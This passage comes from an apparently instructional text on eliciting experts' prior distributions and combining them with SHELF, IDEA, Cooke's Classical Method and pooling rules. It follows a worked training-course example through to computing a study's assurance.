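The interviewer now has a few points and needs a full distribution. The usual procedure is to choose a family of curves, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve), and adjust its parameters until the curve comes as close as possible to the expert's answers. SHELF's *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities*, part of the software that accompanies O'Hagan's framework, measures closeness by least squares. It minimises

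sum over the expert's answers of (F(x) − p)²

where x is a value the expert gave, p is the probability she put below it, and F(x) is the probability that the fitted curve puts below it.

For a normal distribution and symmetrical quartiles, the fit is exact and takes one line of arithmetic. A quarter of a bell curve lies more than 0.6745 standard deviations below its centre, and another quarter lies the same distance above it, so

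standard deviation = (upper quartile − lower quartile) / 1.349

Expert A's quartiles are 0.30 apart, which gives 0.22. The team gets the other two priors in the same way.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Quartiles | 0.25 and 0.55 | 0.10 and 0.30 | −0.05 and 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Central 90% range | 0.03 to 0.77 | −0.04 to 0.44 | −0.27 to 0.47 |
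| Probability that the new course is worse | 4% | 9% | 33% |
| Probability of a gain above 0.2 | 82% | 50% | 33% |

The numbers in the last three rows come from the fitted curves rather than directly from the experts, so the interviewer should read them back. Expert C may not have realised that his curve implies a one-in-three chance that the new course is worse than the usual one. If he doesn't believe that, he should change his quartiles or the interviewer should change the curve. He stands by it, because the new course drops practice sessions that he considers important.

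When the quartiles are at unequal distances from the median, a curve with two adjustable parameters usually can't match all three values. In a worked example from SHELF, two experts agree on a median of 30% for a candidate's share of the vote, with quartiles of 25% and 40%. The fitted beta distribution, which is confined between two end points, gives a 28.3% chance that the share is below 25%, compared with the experts' 25% chance. It also implies a 5% chance that the candidate gets less than 15.2% of the vote. The experts can accept these figures or revise their answers.

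Sometimes the feedback leads experts to choose a different family of distributions. At a workshop that O'Hagan ran on the growth of long-term illness among people over 85, the first fitted curve was symmetrical, and the group rejected it because their beliefs were skewed. They accepted a log-normal curve, which has a long right tail, shifted to start at −2%. O'Hagan pointed out that this ruled out any fall of more than 2%. The group knew that this wasn't strictly realistic but decided it was close enough.

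### Same quartiles, different tails

Three quantiles don't determine a distribution. *Practical Challenges and Methodological Flexibility in Prior Elicitation* (Stefan, Evans and Wagenmakers, 2019) shows that several families of distributions can fit the same quartiles equally well, so what is supposed to be the expert's prior partly reflects the researcher's choice of family. This is easy to reproduce with expert A's answers.

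| Family fitted to A's quartiles | Effect below 0 | Effect above 0.8 | Effect above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 7% | 7% | 3% |
| Beta, from −0.2 to 1.0 | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Log-normal, starting at 0 | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The normal, Student t and beta curves match her quartiles exactly. The log-normal curve has 23%, 53% and 73% of its probability below her three values, instead of 25%, 50% and 75%, a difference few experts would notice. Yet it gives harm no probability and makes an effect above 1.0 about 15 times as likely as the normal curve does.

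Software can't settle which distribution to use by picking the best fit. With only three answers from the expert, SHELF's best-fitting family will usually be the skew-normal, simply because it has three adjustable parameters. The Student t distribution looks like a bell curve with fatter tails, and its degrees of freedom control how fat they are. SHELF sets the degrees of freedom to 3 unless the user changes them, rather than estimating them from the expert's answers.

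It makes more sense to exclude families of curves on substantive grounds than to ask expert A about the tails, for example for the probability that the effect exceeds 0.8, because few people can reliably tell a 4% chance from a 7% chance. A log-normal curve starting at zero is wrong for any course that could do harm. A beta curve needs end points that the expert will treat as absolute, which is natural for a percentage but awkward for an effect size. This leaves the normal and Student t curves for expert A. The team can plan with the normal and repeat the calculations with the Student t.

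In practice, the choice of distribution may make little difference. Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022), in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, asked six psychologists at the University of Amsterdam what "small-to-medium" effects look like in their fields. Each psychologist could put up to ten chips in each of ten bins from 0 to 1, then adjust the fitted curve. The normal and Student t versions of each psychologist's prior hardly differed. The priors differed far more between psychologists, with peaks ranging from 0.1 to 0.6. Three psychologists put over 70% of their probability above 0.5, although Cohen called 0.5 a "medium" effect.

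With 60 people per arm, the upper tail matters even less, because power is already 99% at an effect of 0.8. The probability the expert assigns to effects near zero deserves more attention.

### A lump at "no effect"

Some experts, like the doctor with the coronavirus drug, believe that a treatment either works or does nothing. A single bell curve cannot express that belief.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that the course has no effect. If it has an effect, her median estimate is 0.30 and her quartiles are 0.20 and 0.40. Her prior is a mixture, with 30% of the probability at exactly zero and the other 70% spread over a normal curve. Under this prior, the chance that the course does harm is less than 2%.

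If the interviewer asks only for her overall quartiles, her correct answers are 0, 0.22 and 0.35. A normal curve fitted to those numbers gives a 23% chance of harm, more than ten times the chance she actually gives it, because the curve spreads the probability she put on exactly zero across values on both sides.

It's better to ask in two steps, first for the probability that the treatment has any effect, and then for quartiles assuming it does. SHELF includes a function for eliciting mixtures. The person running the session also has to keep track of what the experts assumed. Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues told their psychologists to suppose that the effect was real and positive, which suited their purpose of comparing such priors with a hypothesis of exactly zero effect. Using the same curves to plan a study would leave out the possibility that the effect is zero or negative.

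An effect of exactly zero is plausible for a drug that never reaches its target, but less so for a training course, because almost any change in teaching will move scores a little. For the course, the lump is a convenient approximation for effects too small to matter, and a narrow curve around zero would work as well. Either way, the prior should keep the expert's 30%, because a larger sample can't make an ineffective course work.

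### Working backwards from imagined results

All these methods require the expert to express uncertainty in numbers. In *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, Ouyang, Eng and colleagues avoid this by asking only for best guesses. They show the expert imaginary results, ask what she would conclude from each, and infer the prior that would explain her answers.

This works because a person with a strong prior moves less in response to data. If the prior and the sampling error are both normal, the expert's conclusion should be

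conclusion = prior mean + w × (result − prior mean)

where the weight on the data is w = prior variance / (prior variance + SE²). Turning this round gives

prior variance = SE² × w / (1 − w)

Suppose an expert expects an effect of 0.10, and says that if the 120-person study found 0.40, she would revise her estimate to 0.25. That is halfway between 0.10 and 0.40, so w is 0.5 and her prior variance equals SE². Her prior standard deviation therefore equals the standard error, 0.18.

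Ouyang and colleagues tried the method with ten clinicians involved in Walk 'n Watch, a Canadian trial of an exercise programme for people recovering from a stroke. The hospitals switched from usual care to the programme in stages, so any general change over time could be mistaken for an effect of the programme. The researchers therefore wanted a prior for this time trend rather than for the treatment effect. They defined the trend as the change between 2021 and 2022 in how many metres patients receiving usual care could walk in six minutes.

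The clinicians answered 16 questions, the first without any data. The other 15 each paired a sample size (10, 30 or 100 patients from each year) with an observed change (none, 10 metres better or worse, or 30 metres better or worse). For each clinician, the researchers found the normal prior whose predicted answers came closest to the actual ones. They measured how consistent the clinician's answers were by the root mean square of the differences between the predicted and actual answers.

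The first round went badly. The inferred prior means ran from −30.8 to 3.8 metres and the standard deviations from 0.2 to 118.6 metres, and only three clinicians had typical gaps under 3 metres. The researchers then explained that a consistent answer lies between the clinician's initial belief and the data, and moves towards the data as the sample grows. They showed each clinician where their answers had broken this pattern. Seven clinicians revised their answers. Five of them had started with typical gaps of about 6 metres or more, and four of those five got below 4 metres. For one clinician, who had apparently misunderstood the task, the inferred prior mean moved from 0.9 to −26.7 metres and the standard deviation fell from 118.6 to 21.3 metres.

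This shows that clinicians can do the task with help, but not that the priors are more accurate, since they had learned from the feedback what consistent answers look like, and some felt under pressure to revise. Consistent answers can also produce a bad prior. One clinician ended with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.0 metres and no inconsistency, which implies that seeing even a 30-metre change among 100 patients from each year would not have changed their view.

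Another weakness is that the questions gave average distances and numbers of patients but not how much patients varied, which the formula needs to calculate the standard error. If a clinician imagined less variation than the researchers assumed, they would trust the data more, and the formula would give them too wide a prior.

Even so, asking an expert about one imagined result is a good way to check his quartiles. Under expert C's prior, if the training study found an effect of 0.40, he should estimate the true effect at about 0.28. If he says 0.15 instead, his answer implies a prior standard deviation of 0.08, far below the 0.22 from his quartiles, and the interviewer should ask him which answer he would rather change.

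## Combining several experts

The three experts disagree about the training course's effect. Expert A's prior has a median of 0.40, expert B's 0.20 and expert C's 0.10, so the 120-person study has 59% power at A's median and 9% at C's. To plan with a single prior, the team can get the experts to agree on one through discussion, or it can average their separate answers with a formula. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on eliciting priors for clinical trials, of which 17 used a formula and 12 relied on discussion.

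### SHELF: agreeing on an impartial view

O'Hagan's framework, SHELF, relies on discussion, but only after each expert has committed to an answer.

1. Each expert privately gives limits, a median, and quartiles or tertiles.
2. The facilitator shows everyone the individual answers, and the experts explain their reasons.
3. The group agrees on what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the answers and hearing the discussion.

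Because of the imaginary observer, no expert has to give up an opinion. Expert A can still think the missing practice sessions don't matter, as long as she and expert C agree on how much weight an outsider would give his worry about them.

*Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, by Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, describes a session at the drug company Novartis. Five experts judged how far an asthma drug would reduce attacks if it lowered a marker of inflammation by 65%. For the group stage, the facilitator asked for probabilities instead of a median, so that people wouldn't simply defend the numbers they had already given. The group agreed that the observer would give a probability of 30% to a reduction below 25%, 30% to one above 40%, and 50% to one below 35%. The curve fitted to these judgements had a median of 33% and a central 90% range from 12% to 56%.

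The meeting took four hours and needed a recorder as well as a facilitator. The whole assessment, including the evidence dossier, took about two months, and Novartis had given its first facilitators three days of training. The hardest part is often finding a day when four to eight people are free. Jiang and colleagues reject SHELF for rare diseases because flying experts in from several countries costs too much. Holzhauer and colleagues allow video meetings but find that people can't concentrate in them for as long. Despite these difficulties, 8 of the 14 publications on rare diseases in Morgan and colleagues' review combined their experts' opinions through discussion.

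A confident or senior expert can dominate the discussion, so that the "group" prior is mostly one person's. The facilitator has to notice this and draw out the others. Sometimes the experts can't agree even on what an outsider would think, and the group splits. Agreeable conversation can also make everyone surer without adding any evidence. You can't tell from a narrow group curve whether the experts pooled their knowledge or talked each other into overconfidence.

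### IDEA: discuss, then answer alone

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It starts much as SHELF does. The experts answer alone, the analyst shows everyone's answers as anonymous box plots, and the group discusses why they differ. Then each expert answers again in private, and the analyst averages the second answers.

Because the experts don't have to agree, the discussion can be short, and a team can run several sessions and combine the results. Jiang and colleagues find that 15 minutes of discussion is generally enough for two quantities, and they offered their own experts a choice of three online workshops. They estimate that preparation takes two weeks to four months and the elicitation takes two to six weeks. All the experts should approve the final distribution, because an average can be something that none of them believes.

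Anonymous plots reduce the influence of seniority, at least until someone defends a number aloud. A forceful speaker can still shift the second answers, although the others don't have to tell the group that they changed theirs. Experts tend to engage less if the team does everything by email. Those who attend different sessions hear different arguments, so part of the disagreement between sessions may come from who was in the room.

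In IDEA, each expert gives a range and chooses its confidence level, so one expert's low value may be the bottom of a 60% range and another's the bottom of a 95% range. The analyst has to convert the ranges to the same confidence level before averaging them.

Jiang and colleagues also recommend telling experts how many patients' data their prior is equivalent to, and having them adjust it if it would dominate the trial's data. For the training course, a prior with standard deviation s carries as much information as a study with 2/s² people per arm. Expert B's prior is equivalent to 91 people per arm, more than the 60 the team can enrol. That would be a good reason to widen an analysis prior, but a design prior should record what B believes, so the team shouldn't ask B to widen it just because the study is small.

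### The Classical Method: weights from a test

Roger Cooke's Classical Method gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts answer "seed" questions, to which the team knows the answers and they don't, in the same form as the real question. The method then scores them on two things. *Calibration* measures whether the true answers fall in each part of an expert's distributions as often as they should, and *informativeness* measures how narrow the distributions are. Each expert's weight is

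weight = calibration × informativeness, divided by the total for all experts

except that an expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

If the experts give quartiles, a quarter of the true answers should fall in each of the four ranges. Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares that actually do. For q questions, the calibration score is

D = Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / 0.25)

calibration = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2qD

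which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With ten questions, the score falls quickly:

| True answers in the four ranges, lowest to highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.94 |
| 6, 1, 1, 2 | 0.11 |
| 8, 1, 1, 0 | 0.002 |

The expert in the bottom row habitually guesses too high, so the method rightly gives her less weight. The middle row is more worrying because only three answers have moved, yet that expert gets about an eighth of the weight of the expert in the top row if their distributions are equally narrow. Even if two experts were both perfectly calibrated, one's score would be at least five times the other's about one time in five, by luck alone.

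Ten questions are too few to rank experts reliably. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Good questions are also hard to write. They should test the same knowledge as the real question, but the experts mustn't already know the answers, and for a rare disease there may be few established facts to ask about. The method also assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will estimate the treatment effect well.

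There is solid evidence for performance weights, though. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, analysed answers from 530 experts to 580 questions in their own fields. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, pooling their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved accuracy by 29%. Pooling them with performance weights improved it by 58%. So half of the gain came from using whole distributions, which doesn't require testing the experts.

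For the training course, the best seed questions would be about the results of other course evaluations that the experts haven't read. If the team can't find at least ten, it should weight the experts equally.

### Three ways to average

Whichever weights the team chooses, it still has to decide what to average. Let expert i have weight wᵢ and density fᵢ(x), the height of that expert's curve at effect x, and let the weights add up to 1. The linear pool averages the heights of the curves:

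f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + w₃f₃(x)

The logarithmic pool multiplies them, with each raised to the power of its weight:

f(x) = c × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × f₃(x)^w₃

where the constant c makes the total probability 1. Quantile averaging works sideways. If Qᵢ(p) is the effect below which expert i puts probability p, then

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + w₃Q₃(p)

For example, the lower quartiles of A, B and C are 0.25, 0.10 and −0.05, so the group's lower quartile is 0.10. With equal weights, the three methods give these results.

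| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.233 | 0.224 | 0.233 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Central 90% range | −0.15 to 0.64 | −0.08 to 0.53 | −0.09 to 0.56 |
| Probability that the new course is worse | 15% | 12% | 12% |
| Probability of an effect above 0.5 | 13% | 7% | 9% |

The linear and logarithmic pools have nearly the same centre but different tails. The study reaches 80% power at an effect of about 0.5, and the linear pool makes an effect that large nearly twice as likely as the logarithmic pool does.

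The linear pool is wider because it counts disagreement as uncertainty:

variance of the linear pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means

Here the linear pool's variance is 0.040 + 0.016 = 0.056, and more than a quarter of it comes from disagreement between the experts. The other two methods leave this disagreement out. When the experts' curves are normal, the logarithmic pool's variance is the reciprocal of the average of 1/variance, and the standard deviation from quantile averaging is the average of the experts' standard deviations, so neither depends on the experts' means. If expert A had said 1.0 instead of 0.40, the linear pool's standard deviation would rise to 0.45, while the logarithmic pool's would stay at 0.19 and that from quantile averaging at 0.20.

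*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that quantile averaging always gives the same mean as the linear pool and a lower variance.

### When disagreement should widen the prior

Whether the extra width is useful depends on why the experts disagree. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees it. Each is then almost certain that the bed they checked is empty and divides the remaining probability equally between the other two. The linear pool gives only a 50% chance that the monster is under the third bed. The logarithmic pool gives about 95%, because a near-zero probability from either expert sharply lowers the pooled probability for that bed. This is much more sensible, since the experts looked in different places and their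 combined evidence is stronger than either's alone.

Experts A, B and C have read the same dossier and draw different conclusions from it, mainly about how much the practice sessions matter. If each had independent evidence and had started with no opinion, it would be right to multiply their curves outright, which would give a standard deviation of 0.11. But three people reading the same papers doesn't justify that much certainty. The team doesn't know which expert is right, and a study plan should allow for that, so the team should use the linear pool.

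The strongest argument against the linear pool is that it can overstate uncertainty. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that this happens when each expert's distribution is already as wide as it should be. The pool works better when the experts are individually overconfident, because their disagreement widens the pooled distribution and partly corrects for their own distributions being too narrow.

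In practice, overconfidence seems to be the bigger danger. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested the methods on 49 elicitation studies by checking whether true answers fell where the combined distributions implied they should. At the 5% level, quantile averaging failed in 28 of the studies, the equal-weight linear pool in 2 and the performance-weighted pool in 3. A perfectly calibrated method would fail in two or three by chance. The IDEA protocol recommends quantile averaging because it is simple, and Jiang and colleagues call the evidence on it mixed. They also supply code for the linear pool, which is the better choice for a team using IDEA.

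The logarithmic pool also gives zero probability to any effect that at least one expert rules out, whatever the others think. Suppose the interviewer had fitted a log-normal curve starting at zero to expert A's answers because it was convenient. The pool would then rule out any harm from the course, although expert C gives harm a one-in-three chance.

### Testing the methods on the same experts

Williams and colleagues compared equal weights, the Classical Method and SHELF while preparing a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Their three experts were specialists who had helped develop or study the test, and two had helped write the trial's grant application. Each expert first answered ten seed questions alone online, giving limits, quartiles and a median for each. One question was what percentage of people with the most common form of the disease in Ireland were male.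 Later, the experts met and used SHELF to answer the same questions as a group.

That gave the researchers individual and group answers to questions they could mark. They formed an equal-weight linear pool from the individual answers. For the Classical Method, they calculated the weights from nine questions and tested the pool on the tenth, repeating this for each question in turn. They used three scores:

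- **Squared error** is the squared distance between the median and the true answer.
- **Logarithmic score** is minus the logarithm of the curve's height at the true answer, so it heavily penalises an expert who thought the truth very unlikely.
- **Quadratic score** is twice the height at the true answer, minus a penalty that is larger for narrower curves.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Equal weights | Classical Method | SHELF |
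|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (lower is better) | 2,939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 | 14.7 | 18.8 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 | 37.3 | 36.3 | 34.9 |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

SHELF ranked first on two scores and the Classical Method on one. Equal weighting did better than every individual expert on two scores, but its squared error was slightly larger than expert 3's. However, nobody could have known beforehand that expert 3 was the best one to ask, and a team that picked one expert at random would have had a one-in-three chance of getting expert 1.

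The ranking of the three methods depends on which curves are fitted to the experts' answers. Williams (2022), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials*, rescored the same answers after fitting a different family of curves, which allowed a different spread on each side of the median. SHELF now had the lowest squared error but the worst quadratic score of the three. Only SHELF's first place on the logarithmic score stayed the same. On that score, expert 3 now beat both equal weights and the Classical Method.

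The comparison also favoured SHELF because the experts at the meeting were answering the questions for the second time, with a facilitator there to clear up misunderstandings. Some of the improvement may come from that rather than from the group's discussion. The squared errors are on different scales. An error of 10 percentage points on one question counts as 100, while an error of one case per 100,000 people on another counts as 1, so a few questions can decide the result. The comparison used only three experts and ten questions about established facts, none of which was a treatment effect.

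SHELF produced the narrowest distributions, but the true answer still lay within the group's limits on nine of the ten questions, compared with one, eight and seven for the individual experts. In this small test, at least, the discussion didn't make the experts overconfident, as groupthink could have.

The weights were less stable than the scores. In the 2020 analysis, the Classical Method gave experts 1, 2 and 3 weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48. In the 2022 analysis, the weights for experts 2 and 3 were 0.73 and 0.27. Williams had also recruited seven specialists from outside the trial. When he pooled all ten experts using the seven questions they had in common, one of the outside specialists got 97% of the weight, so a team using the pooled result would have been planning with essentially one expert's beliefs.

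Equal weights had a different problem when the researchers turned to the trial itself. For the chance that the new test would detect the disease six months early, the linear pool had peaks near 0.8 and 1, with a dip around 0.9. No theory of the test would make 0.9 less likely than both 0.8 and 1. The dip appeared only because three narrow curves didn't overlap much. The training experts' curves are wide enough to merge into a single peak, but a team whose pool has several peaks should ask the experts whether they really think the values in between are less likely.

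On this evidence, a team that can arrange a properly run meeting should have one. There is much less reason to prefer SHELF to a discussion followed by private answers and an equal-weight pool, because Williams and colleagues didn't test that combination. With three experts and no seed questions, the training team chooses the discussion and equal-weight pool. Experts A, B and C keep their original answers after the discussion, so the team's prior is the linear pool of those answers, with mean 0.23 and standard deviation 0.24.

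### How many experts are enough

Each expert's error has a part that all the experts share, perhaps because they have read the same inflated studies, and a part that is their own. Averaging the estimates of k experts reduces only the individual part:

error variance of the average = shared variance + individual variance / k

The shared fraction of the total variance equals the correlation between two experts' errors. If a single expert's estimate of the course's effect is typically off by 0.20, the typical error of the average is as follows.

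| Experts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The right-hand column may be the realistic one. Williams and colleagues cite an investigation that found correlations of 0.67 or higher between experts in 93% of the studies it tested. In their own elicitation, the correlation was 0.68 between experts 2 and 3 but −0.63 between experts 1 and 2, which shows that ten questions are too few to learn much about any one pair.

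With a correlation of 0.67, going from three experts to twelve barely helps. Three experts with a correlation of 0.3 do better than any number with a correlation of 0.67, so the team should look for people who are likely to be wrong in different ways. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research on averaging forecasts, makes the same point about forecasters with similar training and overlapping information. If experts A and B both teach courses like the new one, another instructor would add little, but someone who has evaluated courses that failed might add a lot.

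Experts can share an error, as Williams's ten specialists did when he asked them what percentage of cases in Hong Kong ran in the family. The answer was 1.2%, but all ten gave a median at least twice that, and only three gave limits that included the true figure. Another ten specialists from the same background would probably have been wrong in the same direction.

The spread between experts reflects only their individual errors, not the errors they share. If A, B and C all overestimate the effect by 0.1, their medians are as far apart as if they were right on average, and the linear pool is no wider. Researchers can detect a shared error only by comparing past forecasts with results.

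Morgan and colleagues report that most protocols recommend between 4 and 10 experts, and they cite a study outside clinical trials that found diminishing benefits beyond 12. That range seems about right when experts give distributions. When they give single-number forecasts, even a large panel may not produce a stable average. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' errors seem to have very fat tails, meaning that very large errors are fairly common. In his simulations, averages of such forecasts didn't necessarily stabilize as the number of forecasts grew, because new extreme forecasts kept shifting them.

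Three experts are fewer than most protocols recommend. The training team should try to recruit two more, but it shouldn't delay the study to reach twelve.

### Reporting the disagreement

A pooled curve alone hides the individual judgements behind it. Holzhauer and colleagues plot each expert's judgements, labelled by letter instead of name, beside the linear pool and the group's agreed distribution. Readers can then see whether the group moved towards one expert's view and whether it ended up more certain than its members.

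The training team should publish the same kind of plot, along with the weights, the range of medians (0.10 to 0.40), and the reason for that range: expert C thinks dropping the practice sessions will hurt, and expert A doesn't. Knowing the reason is more useful than having a more precise standard deviation, because it suggests something to investigate before enrolling anyone. Publishing the individual curves also lets a sceptical reader leave one out. This is easy with a linear pool, because power averaged over the pool is the weighted average of the separate experts' figures.

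A single prior is sometimes the wrong summary of several experts' beliefs. Suppose three experts expect an effect of 0 and three expect 0.6, each with a normal prior and a standard deviation of 0.1. Logarithmic pooling and quantile averaging both give a normal distribution centred on 0.3, with a 68% chance that the effect is between 0.2 and 0.4. Each expert puts that chance at about 2%. The linear pool also puts it at about 2% and has two separate peaks, but reporting only its mean of 0.3 and standard deviation of 0.32 would suggest a single broad peak.

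Morgan and colleagues describe splitting a group of experts into optimists and pessimists and giving each side its own prior. They object that the two priors could lead to conflicting conclusions from the same data. They also mention having a second panel decide how much weight each view deserves, but this may only shift the disagreement to that panel.

Knowing that experts' conclusions conflict is useful for planning. A study with 60 people per arm has 91% power at the optimists' central value, but at the pessimists' central value the course has no effect and a significant result would be a false positive. Enrolling more people would change little under either view. The team would do better to ask both camps what they expect to see in the first few weeks of the course, and to check that first.

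## Assurance: power averaged over the prior

Once the training team has a prior, it can calculate the study's power at each possible effect size and average the results, giving more weight to the effects its experts think more likely. This average is the study's *assurance*, the probability that the study will succeed given the experts' current beliefs.

In *Using prior elicitation and Bayesian thinking to help shape decision making*, Nicky Best, a statistician at GSK, gives a small example in which a trial protocol assumes a drug improves patients' scores by 2 points. With 200 patients per arm and a standard deviation of 6.2, the trial has 90% power to detect that improvement. The experts consider four possible effects and think 2 points is the most likely, but they give it only a 40% chance.

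| True effect (points) | Experts' probability | Power | Probability × power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 36% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 10% | 99.8% | 10.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 57% |

So a trial with 90% power has a 57% chance of success. The figures differ because the 90% applies only if the effect is exactly 2 points.

Best then goes back to a real cancer trial that failed. Its designers gave it 90% power to detect a hazard ratio of 0.78, meaning that events such as deaths would occur at 78% of the control group's rate. A smaller trial had estimated the ratio at 0.75, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 1.23. Based on that result alone, the assurance would have been 68%, which leaves a 32% chance of failure. It is therefore not very surprising that the large trial failed, with an estimated ratio of 1.02. Even 68% may have been too high because,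 as Best notes, the treatments and patients differed between the two trials.

### Where the idea came from

In 1982, Crook and Good averaged power over a prior and called the result the "strength" of a test, according to *A review of Bayesian perspectives on sample size derivation for confirmatory trials* (Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues, 2020). In clinical trials, the idea goes back to 1986, when David Spiegelhalter and Laurence Freedman proposed using a prior to choose a trial's size. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Blackburn, in *Monitoring clinical trials*, applied the same averaging to trials already under way, to help organisers judge what they would gain by enrolling more patients.

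Ren and Oakley (2013, *Assurance calculations for planning clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*) credit the name "assurance" to O'Hagan and Stevens, who used the method in 2001 to choose sample sizes for cost-effectiveness trials. O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell (2005, *Assurance in clinical trial design*) extended it to two-sided tests and to trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent. They argued that researchers should often choose the sample size to reach a desired assurance rather than a desired power. Rufibach, Burger and Abt (2016, *Bayesian predictive power*) described the calculation as routine in drug development.

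The terminology is still inconsistent. Kunzmann and colleagues found a dozen names for this quantity, including "average power", "predictive power" and "hybrid Neyman–Pearson–Bayesian probability". Some authors also use "expected power" or "probability of success" for something slightly different, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing figures from two papers.

### The formula for a normal prior

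Suppose the training study succeeds if it finds a significant result in the new course's favour. Its estimate must then exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 0.358. If the true effect is δ, the chance of that is

power = Φ((δ − 1.96 × SE) / SE)

To average this over a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation s, the team can use the expert's forecast of the study's estimate, which is also normal, with mean m and variance s² + SE². The assurance is the part of the forecast that lies above the cut-off:

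assurance = Φ((m − 1.96 × SE) / √(s² + SE²))

*Statistical Power Calculations Revisited*, by Gualavisi, Kessler and Masoero, gives a similar formal proof for A/B tests, the randomised experiments that companies run on their websites. Their version also counts significant results in the wrong direction. If s is zero, the formula gives ordinary power. *Power Calculations for Replication Studies* (2020) has the same formula for a prior taken from an earlier study, and it also approaches ordinary power as that study gets larger.

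For expert A, the calculation is (0.40 − 0.358) / √(0.049 + 0.033) = 0.15, and 56% of the standard normal distribution lies below 0.15.

| | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Power at the mean | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.40 | 0.22 | 59% | 56% |
| Expert B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 19% | 25% |
| Expert C | 0.10 | 0.22 | 8% | 19% |
| Linear pool | 0.23 | 0.24 | 25% | 33% |

Under Expert C's prior, the study has a 6% chance of finding that the new course is significantly worse. Counting those results too would raise his power to 9%.

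The pool isn't a normal curve, but its assurance needs no new formula. Assurance multiplies the power at each effect by the prior's density there and adds up the products. The pool's density is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃, so the sum splits into three parts, one for each expert:

pool's assurance = w₁ × (A's assurance) + w₂ × (B's assurance) + w₃ × (C's assurance)

With equal weights, assurance is the average of 56%, 25% and 19%, which is 33%. Dropping A lowers it to 22%, and dropping C raises it to 40%. The choice of pooling rule matters less here, since the logarithmic pool gives 30% and quantile averaging gives 32%.

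The same rule applies when the prior puts some probability on exactly no effect. An example is the expert who gave a 30% chance that the course does nothing, and otherwise expected an effect of 0.30, with quartiles of 0.20 and 0.40. The chance of a significant result in the course's favour is 2.5% if the course does nothing and, by the formula, 40% if it works. Her assurance is therefore 0.3 × 2.5% + 0.7 × 40%, or about 29%.

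### No study can beat the prior

A researcher can bring power as close to 100% as she likes by enrolling more people, but she can't do the same with assurance because, as Ren and Oakley put it, we can't "beat the prior". A very large study would measure the true effect almost exactly, so it would succeed if the course is better and fail if it isn't. Its assurance would therefore equal the prior probability that the course is better.

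For the training course, experts A, B and C put the probability of a benefit at 96%, 91% and 67%, which average to 85%.

| People per arm | Power at the prior mean (0.23) | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 33% |
| 120 | 44% | 46% |
| 289 | 80% | 61% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 73% |
| 4,200 | Over 99% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

A team would need 289 people per arm for 80% power at the prior mean, but about 4,200 for 80% assurance. Most of the extra people would be needed to detect very small benefits, although the team has already decided that a gain under 0.2 isn't worth the course fees.

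Best describes a more extreme case, a drug for a rare disease in which earlier drugs had repeatedly failed. While a mid-stage trial was running, experts who hadn't seen its results agreed on a 25% chance that the drug had any relevant biological activity. If it did, they expected it to slow the patients' decline by about 30%. The trial was negative. Best retrospectively calculates its assurance from the elicited prior as 21%. No affordable trial could have had a much higher assurance, because the prior gave a 75% chance that the drug did nothing useful. Best asks whether the team should have planned an early check for futility.

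O'Hagan's proposal to choose the sample size by assurance needs a target that fits the prior, rather than the customary 80%. Kunzmann and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a worthwhile effect is 51%. A trial with an average power of 80% over the worthwhile effects then has a 41% chance of detecting an effect that is truly worthwhile. Raising that chance to 50% would require an average power above 98%, so the sponsor would have to enroll a very large number of patients to test a treatment with a 49% chance of having no worthwhile effect.

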